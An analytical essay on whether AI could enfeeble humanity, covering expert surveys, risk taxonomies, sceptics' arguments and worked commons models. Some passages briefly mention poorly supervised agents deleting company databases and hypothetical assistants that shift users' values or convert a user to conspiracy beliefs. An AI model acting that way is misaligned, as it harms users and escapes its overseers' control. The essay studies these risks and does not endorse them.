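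This band does not show that experts see at least a 5% chance of AI enfeebling humanity by 2030. Every risk got more than 5%, including exposure to toxic content. When people have 100 points to spread over five boxes, it is easy to leave a few in the last box, and a handful of very worried experts can raise an average by themselves. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. And a catastrophe from overreliance need not involve enfeeblement, since $100 billion of losses from bad AI advice would count.

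Overreliance ranked much higher, at eighth, when the researchers asked everyone to pick the three risks that concerned them most. They suggest that people may respond to whatever is most salient outside their own field, or that they care about things the severity scale does not fully capture. The first explanation would be a reason to trust the severity ranking more, because only the experts who claimed to know about overreliance, initially 111, rated its severity.

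### Whether the survey could register enfeeblement

The scale is suspect because it has no column for skill or autonomy. Its ten areas of harm are physical harm, infrastructure, property, money, the environment, toxic content, differential treatment, rights, democratic norms and privacy, so a loss of skill or autonomy counts only if it causes one of those harms. Where a risk could cause several kinds of harm, MIT FutureTech, the research group that published the survey's severity table, told experts to use the highest level that applied.

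Suppose that by 2030 no engineer in the country can repair the pension software without AI, but every pension arrives on time. Nobody has died or lost money, no infrastructure has failed, and citizens have all the rights they had before. An expert who followed the table would probably have to call this negligible, though it is close to what Russell fears. If the software then broke down and pensioners lost $200 million, the engineers' inability to repair it would contribute to a "severe" harm.

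The scale leaves some room for enfeeblement. Its top level includes an "existential threat to humanity" under physical harm and "authoritarian lock-in" under democratic norms, and an expert who thought dependence would be permanent might use either. One expert on the panel put the chance of catastrophe from loss of agency at 10% under business as usual and 5% with mitigations, reasoning that cheap measures seldom address gradual disempowerment.

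Other experts who explained their severity ratings cited harms that are easier to count. One mentioned lawyers who had filed AI-written briefs containing fabrications, which could easily cost $10,000 in a single case. Another mentioned suicides linked to daily reliance on AI for emotional support. When experts explained their top concerns, which didn't require using the scale, some sounded more like Russell. One described a silent erosion of critical judgement that would be very hard to reverse once institutions depended on AI. Another chose loss of agency because any chance of avoiding the worst outcomes might come within the next five years. The researchers published only a few comments on each risk, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if the scale led experts to focus on deaths and financial losses.

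Saeri and colleagues recognise a similar problem with the welfare of AI systems. None of the ten areas directly included harm to an AI, so they left that risk out of their main charts and warned readers not to take its low rating to mean it is unimportant. They also say experts may find the thresholds easier to picture for security threats than for gradual social change. Enfeeblement deserves some of the same caution, but less, because the scale does include harm to people, and enough lost skill would eventually cause deaths or financial losses.

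The five-year horizon is at least as serious a limitation. The researchers reasonably chose it because looking 10 or 15 years ahead would have added a lot of uncertainty. But a student who chose another subject over engineering in September 2025 would only just have graduated by 2030, and most of today's engineers would still be working. When deskilling happens because newcomers never learn, a profession can take decades to lose its skilled members. A survey that looks ahead only to 2030 would show little of this even if Russell is right, so the low ranking is weak evidence against him, though it doesn't support him either.

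### Lists that put it elsewhere

Grey and Segerie classify risks mainly by cause, and give enfeeblement its own heading. They divide risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, the last of which arise as AI becomes part of larger social systems. Enfeeblement is one of the systemic risks that build up gradually, along with power concentration, mass unemployment, the erosion of shared knowledge and the locking in of present values. None of these requires any AI system to behave badly. Grey and Segerie treat competition as an amplifier of all the other risks rather than a separate category, so they can connect it to enfeeblement without making it the only cause.

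Grey and Segerie's scheme separates loss of purpose from enfeeblement, while Russell keeps them together. Loss of purpose appears in an optional note on "ikigai risks", named after a Japanese word for purpose in life, about sixty pages before the discussion of enfeeblement. The scheme also does not make anyone in particular responsible for dealing with the problem. Grey and Segerie say that responsibility for systemic risks is spread across many actors and that traditional ways of holding people accountable are inadequate.

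The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also classes risks to human autonomy as systemic, along with effects on the labour market. But the autonomy risks it describes are largely risks to individuals, such as weaker critical thinking and too much trust in AI output, rather than to society as a whole.

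AI companies' own documents discuss the subject much less. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the technical reports and similar documentation for seven families of AI models, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, for keywords about different harms. They found that between 2022 and 2025 the developers regularly addressed discrimination, harmful content and factual errors, and increasingly addressed cyberattacks and weapons, while deskilling and addiction were "distinctly underplayed".

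Chalkidis and Søgaard also searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading machine-learning and language-technology conferences. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 were on AI safety. The search found ten on threats to users' thinking or mental health and none on deskilling.

A keyword search can miss studies that use other words and can't distinguish a serious discussion from a passing mention. Researchers who study how people use software also often publish at specialist conferences such as CHI, which was not in the sample, and Chalkidis and Søgaard cite several experiments on AI and skill. Their finding is therefore better evidence that the people who build AI neglect deskilling than that nobody studies it. They may neglect it partly because problems labelled human-computer interaction tend to go to specialists in that field.

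They suggest five reasons for the neglect, and admit that the list rests heavily on their own perception. Companies prioritize harms that the law already covers. They also have a commercial interest in products that people trust and feel comfortable using. Some harms are easier to identify than others, researchers like problems where they can expect quick progress, and universities tend to follow the industry's agenda.

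The point about identifying harms seems most convincing for enfeeblement. A tester can send a model a question and check whether the answer explains how to build a bomb. But no single answer enfeebles anybody, and the corrected code that the junior engineer gets from an AI assistant may be perfectly good. A tester would have to follow the engineer for months to find the harm.

Even if companies accepted everything in *Brainrot*, they might not address the danger that Russell describes. Chalkidis and Søgaard pair deskilling with addiction as threats to users' cognitive and mental health. This framing is a good way to get a company to think about its customers, but it barely covers whether a country can still run its own institutions.

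### A problem between a user and a product

People use these lists to decide what to check. The repository recommends its 24 categories as a checklist for design reviews. Suppose the company selling AI agents to the pensions ministry uses them that way. For overreliance, the company confirms that the agents flag uncertain changes, that an engineer approves every release, and that the manual warns against blind trust. The product rightly passes. The ministry then hires the contractor with the fewest engineers because it is the cheapest, and other ministries do the same.

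Calling the problem overreliance also tends to tie it to AI's mistakes. The Delphi experts rated health care highly vulnerable to overreliance, and the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* attributes this rating to the immediate harm to people when medical AI fails. By that reasoning, overreliance should become less of a risk as AI improves, since it is hard to trust a system too much when it is almost always right. Enfeeblement would grow, however, because people would have less reason to learn to do without the AI.

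A focus on individual users can miss losses of ability that matter only when added up across a society. If the number of people who can maintain essential software without AI fell from 50,000 to 500 in a country of 50 million, a random survey of 2,000 residents would include about two of them before the fall and probably none after. Nearly everyone surveyed would truthfully report that their own abilities had not changed, but the country might be unable to keep its banks and power stations running if the AI failed.

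The choice of category also affects who is expected to act. For most of the 24 risks, the Delphi experts held the developers of general-purpose AI and governments chiefly responsible. But in comments on loss of agency, one expert blamed users and put faith in better AI literacy, while another blamed developers, whose designs determine how much autonomy people keep. On overreliance, a third expert pointed to businesses that buy AI and ignore available safeguards. Each may be right about a badly designed or badly used product, but if enfeeblement is a commons problem, people could lose their skills even if users, businesses and developers all behaved sensibly.

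Saeri and colleagues do discuss such a danger, but in connection with other categories. They cite Kulveit and colleagues to help explain why risks such as power centralisation and inequality remain high even with mitigations. They conclude that technical safeguards on AI models can't solve these problems, which call for competition policy, labour protections and changes in governance. The same argument applies to loss of agency, but readers who look up that risk under human-computer interaction are less likely to find the argument.

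Treating enfeeblement as a product problem still has advantages, because a company can change its product this year and researchers can test whether the change helps. Classifying it as a systemic risk is more accurate, but people can easily neglect a danger that nobody in particular is responsible for. A list could include both, with one entry for the person who trusts a chatbot too much and another for a society with too few people left who can check its machines. The second entry would need its own measure, such as the number of people who can still run an essential service by hand, and someone would have to start counting them well before 2030.

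## The case against ranking enfeeblement among catastrophic risks

People object to listing enfeeblement beside engineered pandemics as a catastrophe for different reasons. Some think it won't happen. Others accept that it might, but don't think it would be a catastrophe. Still others would put other dangers first even if it happened and was terrible. These objections need different kinds of support. Evidence about hiring would help show that a pensions ministry will keep its engineers, but whether a country could live well without engineers also depends on what makes a society go well, which hiring statistics can't settle.

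The best-known sceptics about AI's more dramatic effects, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, mainly doubt that enfeeblement will happen. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity, which transformed society over decades and through institutions that people controlled. But in a July 2026 keynote, published by AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said that a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would be dystopian even if the AI were aligned, with "catastrophic" consequences for dignity and democracy. Russell and Kulveit fear something close to this, though the 2025 essay calls slow-building social harms such as inequality and concentrated power extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

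### Whether people would move to other skills

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, an Egyptian king warns the inventor of writing that it will make people forgetful, because they will rely on marks instead of memory. Parents and teachers later had similar worries about pocket calculators, as people now do about satellite navigation. These worries were partly right, since few people today could recite an epic from memory or find their way across a strange city unaided. But hardly anyone would give up writing to get a better memory. If people usually exchange old skills for more valuable ones, a list of lost skills is not evidence of enfeeblement.

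Narayanan points to the history of programming, which began with machine code and moved through a series of more convenient tools. Each raised productivity nearly tenfold, while employment in software grew by a factor of something like 10,000. He expects the next change to shift programmers' work toward deciding what to build and judging the result. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, add that of 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, automation eliminated only one, the elevator operator. New technology made others, such as the telegraph operator, obsolete by ending demand for the service.

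Historians and sociologists of work have argued for decades about whether machines deskill workers. Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) held that employers use machines to break up skilled jobs and gain control over workers. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) accepts much of this but notes the critics' point that a new technology can create demand for new skills while downgrading existing work. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) gives a darker account of the same history, in which firms adopt a technology because it is efficient, workers lose the skills it replaces, and the loss makes them rely on it more. Both accounts can be true of one industry if the workers who lose their skills are not the people who acquire the new ones.

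The best reply extends the Center for AI Safety's answer about looms. When engines took over physical work, people could move to intellectual work, but AI that could do essentially all intellectual work would leave them no higher skill to move to.

Narayanan doubts that such AI is near. He argues that AI is much better at tasks whose results a machine can check than at those that need judgement or creativity, and in July he said that language models seemed nowhere close to the sudden insights of great science. AI has since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which weakens that example. He could answer that machines can check proofs, but then the limit concerns checking rather than creativity, and people can eventually check much of what he calls steering, such as whether a new policy reduced costs. Machines can't take over people's deciding what they themselves want,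 but this amounts to steering only if people can tell when they haven't got it.

AI agents also need more checking than earlier programming tools. A programmer can safely forget machine code because the software that produces it makes very few mistakes. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Be Wary of Digital Deskilling*, accepts that AI tools help programmers but is suspicious of the claim that simply assigning work to agents is the natural next step. People can safely give up a skill once the tool that replaces it is dependable, but they may give it up before then.

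### Slow adoption and human supervision

Even if AI could do everything, Narayanan and Kapoor would expect people to adopt it slowly. They distinguish four stages: researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, early users learn to work with them, and finally whole organisations change. The last stage takes decades. For example, factory owners who simply replaced their steam engines with electric power gained little, and it took 40 years to develop factories laid out around the assembly line. In a 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they stress that they expect slow effects even if AI improves quickly, so a startling new model is not evidence against their view.

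Software is a hard test of this claim, because few regulations slow its adoption of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the work to a sandwich: engineers decide what to build, somebody writes the code, and engineers then test it, release it and answer for it. AI has compressed the middle layer. In a study they cite of 100,000 developers, agents increased the amount of code written eightfold but the number of releases by only 30%. In another, of developers who chose to share their records, only 44% of the code that agents produced survived into the developers' saved work, so these developers were not accepting everything. The most careless kind of AI coding introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of people working alone, which gives firms a reason to keep people who can read code.

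Radiology provides similar evidence. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. Since then the Mayo Clinic has adopted more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and, according to Prospect, has hired 55% more radiologists.

AI use in late 2026 fits this account only in part. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (Marai, Baaden and colleagues, 2026) mentions a German court that held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI search summaries, so the law can still hold someone responsible for what AI produces. But the paper also describes clinicians who trusted a patient-modelling system unconditionally, in cases where one developer's team knew that some of its predictions were wrong. Doctors' legal responsibility for their patients did not make these clinicians check the predictions. A leading AI conference has also begun piloting AI-assisted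 peer review, although Narayanan warns that automating peer review would give AI control over the direction of research.

Marai and colleagues don't estimate how common such trust is, and nobody else seems to know either. Narayanan and Kapoor think the viral stories of badly supervised agents deleting company databases are newsworthy because they are unusual. Yet they call the lack of data on poorly supervised AI in high-stakes work one of today's most critical gaps. There is good evidence that people are still responsible for consequential work, but much less evidence about how carefully they exercise that responsibility.

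Sceptics may also mean different things when they speak of people staying in charge. In *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant imagines "normal" AI as mostly autonomous, asking for human feedback only occasionally, but isn't sure what Narayanan has in mind. Narayanan compares the human role to that of a crane operator, who does none of the lifting but remains in control. Anyone can see where a crane's load has landed, but an engineer who can't read code has no comparable way to check what an agent has done. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that supervision requires a deep understanding of the system, so their optimism depends on employers continuing to pay for that understanding.

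Slow adoption is also a weaker objection than it seems, because Russell worries about generations that stop learning. Narayanan and Kapoor report that AI affects employment mainly through slower hiring, not layoffs. They cite an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that the number of software engineers in the United States is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. This is reassuring about jobs, as they intend, but slower hiring also means fewer beginners to replace today's supervisors.

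A slow start is also weak evidence about what follows. *AI is not normal technology* objects that AI's effects may be gradual at first even if AI is not continuous with past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to see that far ahead. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers.

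They also describe their view as a prescription as much as a prediction. If the technical obstacles to full automation disappear, they write, people can still choose to keep humans accountable through shared norms, law and policy. This proposal to prevent something like enfeeblement implies that prevention may be necessary. The Center for AI Safety would reply that competition makes such choices hard to sustain.

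### AI as a teacher

Some researchers hope that AI will make people more capable. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) argues that developers should aim for AI that works with human researchers, from first ideas to experiments, and improves both them and itself. Weston and Foerster consider this safer and more achievable than AI that improves only itself. Narayanan similarly argues that learning and tools limit human performance much more than biology does, that a visitor from the ancient past would find modern people superintelligent, and that AI is one more tool people can learn to use.

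AI could be the best teaching tool yet built. It can adapt to a student's pace, explain a specialist subject to an outsider, and help at any hour. Marai and colleagues list such benefits, but also list skills that AI can damage, including recall, writing and problem-solving. They think students can safely explore a concept with AI after attempting a problem, but miss the practice if they get the solution without trying first. Experiments with AI tutors suggest that the results also depend heavily on the tutor's design.

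The reply is that even a good teacher needs a student who wants to learn. Narayanan's keynote illustrates how much effort learning can take. He spends about 10 hours a week learning new topics and ways of working, and if he isn't exhausted by the end of the day, he suspects he has handed too much to AI. He warns of a "dependence spiral", in which people use AI for things they aren't yet good at and lose what little skill they had. He also thinks that people who use agents as black boxes will gradually give up control. Narayanan is a leading sceptic, but he reports feeling the same pressures that writers on enfeeblement describe.

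A professor whose career rewards learning may keep up this routine, but a clerk with a deadline and two children probably won't. The result could be a wider spread of ability, with some people more capable than anyone alive today and many others less so. That would not be enfeeblement in the political sense as long as the capable people were numerous and independent enough to check the machines on everyone's behalf.

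### Noticing and reversing a slow loss

A sceptic may accept that skills will decline for a while but expect society to notice and respond. Imagining the Digital Future's *Tech disruptions of the past teach us such change can be harmful* (2026) holds that people can eventually build guardrails for AI, and compares them to seat belts and antilock brakes. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise rely on resilience, the ability to respond to unforeseen effects. They argue that AI does harm when people deploy it, not when researchers develop it, so individuals, institutions and governments have many chances to intervene.

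The history of seat belts is less reassuring than it seems. Ford began selling the Model T in 1908, but the United States did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968, even though the deaths were easy to count. Lost skill is much harder to detect, as Chalkidis and Søgaard point out. Unlike car crashes, enfeeblement would also impair the people who had to notice and correct the problem. For example, a minister who wanted to know whether the pension engineers still understood their system would have to ask those engineers or the AI agents.

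Institutions may be slow to respond even when a problem is obvious. AI as Normal Technology gives the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost. Narayanan and Kapoor use this to explain why organisations adopt new technology slowly, but the same slowness would also delay a remedy. In the pensions ministry, it might delay the remedy more than the adoption, since buying agents saves money this year while training engineers costs money.

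Still, people would not all lose their abilities at once. Older engineers, foreign experts and stubborn amateurs could go on raising the alarm for decades, and some people are raising it now. The reply is therefore weak at first and gets stronger as these people retire, so a sceptic who relies on correction has a reason to want that correction early.

People can also relearn lost skills. The US Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation in the 2000s and brought it back in 2015, partly for fear that an enemy might disable satellite navigation. This took a few hours of teaching, good textbooks and an institution that could order its students to attend. It was easy partly because merchant officers had never stopped learning to navigate by the stars. Relearning how to run a power grid would be much harder if every country had forgotten, though AI teachers would help if they were still available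 and trustworthy.

### A taste for effort

In the essay *In Praise of Idleness* (1932), the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that belief in the virtue of work does great harm. He thought a four-hour working day would let people with scientific curiosity indulge it and let painters paint without starving. He also thought city people chose passive amusements because work tired them out, and would take up active pleasures again if they had more leisure. A reader who agrees may suspect that people fear enfeeblement because they like effort, and not because its loss would endanger civilisation. People who write books about the future of humanity tend to enjoy hard mental work, and they may be too quick to pity those who don't.

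Bertrand Russell's case for shorter working hours is a serious challenge to anyone who assumes that an easy life is a bad one. But he conceded that using leisure wisely depends on civilisation and education, which is close to Stuart Russell's point that curiosity depends on culture. Bertrand Russell was also defending a four-hour day in which everybody still had some necessary work, so his argument doesn't extend to a world in which nobody's work matters. People working four hours a day would still have practical reasons to learn, and employers would still need them.

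The argument does less to answer the fear of lost control, but a determined sceptic could say that control matters only for what it secures. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a framework in which humanity might control the things it cares about without directly controlling AI, and cites the philosopher Sven Nyholm's challenge to the assumption that having control over AI is good and losing it is bad. If machines reliably and permanently protected people's health, peace and freedom, it would be strange to class people's comfortable dependence on them with extinction. Such dependence would count as an existential catastrophe only if humanity's prospects include deciding for itself what to become, or if the protection might fail when nobody could restore it. Many people would accept the first condition, but it is a value judgement that better evidence about AI would not settle.

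### Competing claims on attention

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that, other things being equal, people should prioritize risks that are soon, sudden and sharp. Such risks leave little time to prepare, unfold too quickly for a response, and aren't preceded by smaller disasters that serve as warnings. An engineered pandemic or a hostile AI could be all three. Enfeeblement would come slowly and probably late, so even someone who considers it equally bad could reasonably work on pandemics first. The Delphi experts' low severity ranking for overreliance fits this view.

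People who join every panic about AI may also lose the credibility they need when the greatest danger arrives. In the Slate Star Codex review of *Human Compatible*, Scott Alexander worried that Russell had based part of the case for AI safety on present-day harms, such as deepfakes and algorithmic bias, for which the evidence of disaster was thin. Alexander was not writing about enfeeblement, and he half withdrew the objection by joking that society doesn't really punish people for being wrong. He also said that extreme claims about the far future are easier to defend than modest claims about the present that the evidence already contradicts. By that standard, a warning that people may one day be unable to govern themselves is easier to defend than a claim that chatbots have already ruined a generation of students.

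The reply to Ord's argument is that a smaller problem can still be the best use of the next pound if almost nobody is working on it. Suppose the benefit of spending *x* on a danger is *k* ln *x*, where *k* measures how much the danger matters. An extra pound is then worth *k*/*x*. If enfeeblement matters a hundredth as much as engineered pandemics but receives a thousandth of the money, the next pound does ten times as much good when spent on enfeeblement as when spent on pandemics. These figures are invented, and the result assumes that the money can buy something useful. A sceptic could say that nobody yet knows what would prevent enfeeblement and, citing Davidson, that people will understand a gradual problem better later.

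Some inexpensive work can't wait, however, because nobody in 2040 will be able to test how well the engineers of 2026 could repair a system without AI.

Work on sudden dangers can also increase dependence on AI. *AI is not normal technology* argues that the United States must not slow its defensive capabilities while its adversaries speed up their offensive ones. A government that took this advice might reasonably hand its network defences to AI agents, and would then have fewer people able to run the defences if it had to switch the agents off.

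## Whether enfeeblement would threaten people whose AI is fully aligned

Fully aligned AI does what the people it serves want. This presents a dilemma for writers who think enfeeblement would remain a danger even then. Such AI will not enfeeble people who don't want to be enfeebled, and if people do want it, it is unclear what has gone wrong.

Both halves have serious support. Russell accepted the first in *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, saying that a properly designed machine would leave people their autonomy. Tom Davidson comes close to the second in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He calls people selfish, close-minded and incompetent, suggests that handing decisions to aligned AI could increase their effective control over events, and warns that refusing could be a grave mistake.

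The dilemma depends heavily on what "want" means. What people want in the moment can differ from what they want on reflection, and their wants may change between the ages of twenty-five and fifty. Individuals also want some things that they can get only by acting together. Each way out of the dilemma relies on one of these complications, and so depends on a particular sense of alignment.

### Machines that do as their owners ask

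An AI that fulfills people's immediate requests can enfeeble them, even if they would hate the result. Hendrycks warns that very helpful AIs could leave people unable to control an increasingly complex world, even though the AIs would only be doing "what we told them to do".

A sceptic can fairly answer that such a machine is not fully aligned, because most requests carry unstated conditions. Someone who asks a machine to cure cancer is also asking it not to take control away from humanity in the process. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, anticipate this answer and reply that designers should make people's long-term agency a separate, top-priority goal, because AI can change what people intend. An assistant that recommends actions affects which actions its user will think of next time. In their computer simulations, truthful assistants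 that never coerced anyone still changed the simulated people's values drastically, even when other influences on those values were ten to a hundred times stronger. The simulated people are very simple, so this is evidence that such drift is possible, but not that it is likely. If it does happen, a machine that serves people's considered preferences may have the same problem, since those can drift too.

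### Owners who overrule the machine

If a machine serves its owner's considered preferences, and these include staying capable, Russell expects people to get round it by designing one that is a little more helpful. People would then become enfeebled even though fully aligned machines were available, because they would be using machines that serve requests instead. Strictly speaking, this leaves the first half of the dilemma intact, since the aligned machines would not have caused the enfeeblement, but policymakers would still want to know how many people would reject them.

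A capable machine would probably foresee the problem. It could ask the junior engineer on the pension team, at a calm moment, whether it should withhold corrected code in future, even when the engineer begs for it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar arrangement, in which a user called Alice, who has health problems, tells an AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy meals. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. If she is just hungry, the assistant should probably refuse. If she has reconsidered and would rather enjoy her meals, it probably shouldn't, but her request may look exactly the same in both cases.

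### Many loyal machines and one commons

The most interesting reason enfeeblement might threaten people whose AI is fully aligned is a commons problem, which does not require weak will, bad design or a change of mind. In an online discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commenter asks whether Kulveit and his co-authors doubt that everyone would get a loyal AI, or think people would lose out even if everyone had one. A commons problem is a reason to think the second.

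Suppose that learning to run the systems a country depends on takes each person 10 units of effort, and that the learner gets back only 2 in pay and satisfaction because machines now do the work. If at least a tenth of the population stays competent, everyone gains 30, because there are enough people to check the machines, repair them in an emergency and change what they do. Below a tenth, nobody gets the 30. In a country of 50 million, one more learner will almost certainly not determine whether there are five million competent people. Each person who considers learning therefore faces a loss of 8, so nobody learns.

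| Situation | Result for each learner | Result for each non-learner |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody learns | – | 0 |
| One person learns | −8 | 0 |
| A tenth learn, unpaid | 22 | 30 |
| A tenth learn, and everyone shares the cost of paying them 8 each | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| Everyone learns | 22 | – |

A machine that serves one person would do this calculation correctly and advise its owner not to study. It would give the same advice if it served the owner's considered preferences, and even if the owner wanted the country to stay capable, because one person's studying would not keep it capable. All 50 million people could want the country to stay capable, and each could have a machine that served them well, yet the country could still become enfeebled. The first half of the dilemma wrongly assumes that if no machine enfeebles its own user against that user's wishes, the machines together will not enfeeble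 everybody.

One system that served everyone could solve the problem by choosing five million people and paying each of them 8 units to learn, or slightly more to make the offer attractive. This would cost 0.8 units per head and leave everybody with 29.2 instead of 0. The system wouldn't have to decide whose interests matter most. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) discusses the economist John Harsanyi's theorem that, roughly, a consistent decision-maker who respects every unanimous preference of a consistent population must maximise some weighted sum of people's utilities. Here any positive weights would favour paying the learners over having none, since everyone is better off. However, the paper casts doubt on building such a system, because central planning on this scale is computationally intractable and AI developers have different incentives.

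Separate loyal machines might try to reach the same result by contract. Each owner would rather give up 0.8 and have a competent country than give up nothing and not have one, but would like it best if only the others gave anything up. If the contract takes effect only when all 50 million people sign, a single holdout can block it. If 90% is enough, every machine has a reason to advise its owner to be in the other 10%. More intelligent machines would not help much, because they would also be better at spotting the chance to avoid contributing.

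A government can compel payment through a tax, and a fully aligned AI has no reason to advise its owner to vote against it, since voting is free and the owner gains 29.2 if the tax passes. So people with fully aligned AI can solve the commons problem in a country with a working democracy and voters who understand what is at stake. The problem is more serious where no authority can collect the money, for instance among countries that each hope the others will train the engineers.

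The example also greatly simplifies people. If exactly five million were already learning, none would want to stop, because each would fall from 22 to 0. A tenth of the population could then stay competent without being paid, though nobody could count learners that precisely and a real threshold would be blurred. Generosity would also change the calculation. If one person had a one in ten million chance of tipping the country over the threshold, that chance would be worth almost nothing to the learner. But the whole population would gain 1.5 billion units from crossing the threshold, so the same chance would be worth 150 units to them. A machine whose owner cared about strangers as much as about themselves would recommend studying.

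Some people also like learning. If one person in eight enjoyed it enough to reduce its burden to 1 unit, they would gain by learning, and the country would pass the threshold on its own. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins similarly objects to a more sophisticated model of the problem because its people are identical and its generations do not overlap. The objection to identical people also applies to my example, which has 50 million identical citizens. How much enjoyment helps depends on which skills people like learning, since five million chess players could not use that skill to repair a pension system.

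The model Robbins criticises comes from *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026). In it, a good decision needs both general and personal knowledge. An investor, for example, has to understand how shares and bonds work and how much risk their own household can bear. Studying produces both kinds, and the general knowledge spreads to everybody. An AI agent that gives accurate personal advice makes studying less worthwhile, so people study less and the shared stock of general knowledge shrinks. The advice improves each person's decisions today but makes everyone's later decisions worse. If people's effort responds strongly enough to incentives and the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears.

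Acemoglu and his co-authors therefore find that people can be worse off with more accurate advice, and they consider rules that would deliberately make AI advice less precise. An AI loyal to one owner would never do this unprompted, since its owner would get worse advice while strangers got most of the benefit. The complete collapse is less certain, because it becomes only partial if AI can generate some general knowledge without people. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) sets aside the more catastrophic framing but keeps the point that a market will not sustain enough learning when most of the benefit goes to others.

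Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, applies the same reasoning to professions. A firm that cuts an entry-level job keeps the whole saving, while every firm that might later have hired an experienced worker shares the loss. Lovett presents the exhaustion of a profession's expertise as a prediction, not an observation, and assumes that AI will continue to need human oversight in important work.

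That assumption accounts for much of the 30 units in the example. If machines never made a serious mistake, people would gain little from being able to check and repair them. The 30 would have to come from being able to change what the machines do, or from the value people place on governing themselves. If people valued neither, there would be no commons problem.

### Competition that penalises restraint

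Competition can have a similar effect even if each person would benefit from their own learning. Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, models people who decide how much of their thinking to leave to AI, and finds that they leave more to it than a planner who counted the effects on everyone would choose. Meng gives three reasons: heavy use makes a widespread AI failure more likely, reduces society's ability to check AI's work, and raises the standard of output that everyone else has to meet. The first two matter mainly if AI makes mistakes, but the third would remain even if AI were perfect.

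In Meng's model a person who produces *y* when the average is *ȳ* receives

*u* = *y* − χ max(0, *ȳ* − *y*)

where χ is the strength of the penalty for falling behind. Suppose that engineers who leave everything to AI produce 10, those who stay in practice produce 8, χ is 0.5, and staying in practice is worth another 2.5 to the engineer in later years. An engineer who practises alone gets 8 − 1 + 2.5, or 9.5, which is less than the 10 available from giving up. If all the engineers practise, the average falls to 8, the penalty disappears, and each gets 10.5. Every engineer's machine would correctly recommend giving up, and every engineer would be worse off as a result.

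This problem is easier to solve than the commons problem because once everyone practises, nobody gains by stopping. The machines would only have to arrange for their owners to start together. But this is true only because the formula doesn't reward coming first. If the engineers were bidding for the ministry's pension contract, one who secretly stopped practising could win it, so someone would have to enforce the agreement.

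As in the commons problem, the relations between owners can fail even if each machine serves its owner's considered preferences perfectly. A machine that serves only one owner can't repair those relations alone.

### The later self who approves

The argument so far assumes that people's considered preferences stay the same, but they may change. In *If We Succeed*, Russell asks which version of a person a machine should help: the one in 2022, the one in 2035, or some average of the two. The essay refers readers to the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2020). The question is especially difficult for AI because the machine's help may determine what the person is like in 2035.

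Two years later Russell co-authored the paper that describes Alice, in which Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to this question. They illustrate one with Bob, who doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. Bob initially values the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who values each further exposure at 100. A system that adds up his satisfaction as he feels it at the time gets a total of −100 after one period, 0 after two and 100 after three, so it will convert him if it plans more than two periods ahead.

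Dependence might develop in the same way. An engineer may dislike the first months of not understanding the code, then stop minding, and eventually be irritated when a machine explains anything.

The other answers are also unsatisfactory. If only the final self's opinion counts, the machine can produce a final self who is pleased. If only the initial self's opinion counts, the machine may still be teaching someone programming at fifty because they wanted to be a programmer at twenty-two. Under the most cautious answer, the machine may act only if every self the person might become would like the result at least as much as if the machine had done nothing. In many cases only doing nothing passes this test. That would prevent enfeeblement, because the person would not come to depend on the machine, but they would also get no help from it.

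A compromise that averages the judgments of earlier and later selves depends on how it weights them. Suppose today's self scores a capable life at 10 and a dependent one at 4. A person who has become dependent scores their own life at 10, because a very good machine looks after them. A person who has stayed capable is harder to please and scores theirs at 6. If today's self has weight *w*, the capable life scores 10*w* + 6(1 − *w*) and the dependent life scores 4*w* + 10(1 − *w*), so the capable life wins only if *w* is more than 0.4. If the machine weights every year equally and today's outlook will last for five of the next fifty years, *w* is 0.1 and the dependent life wins by 9.4 to 6.4.

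One response is to discount the dependent person's approval because it may be what philosophers call an adaptive preference, one that people form by adjusting to what is available to them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum on such preferences. The concern is usually about people who have come to accept oppression or deprivation. Someone who can no longer program and says they never really wanted to may be a milder case.

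However, the same suspicion applies to people who value effort. They grew up having to work and may have learned to like what they couldn't avoid, so if adaptation is enough to discredit a preference, it discredits theirs too. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes the problem harder by pointing out that when values really change, the new ones need not be better informed or more rational than the old.

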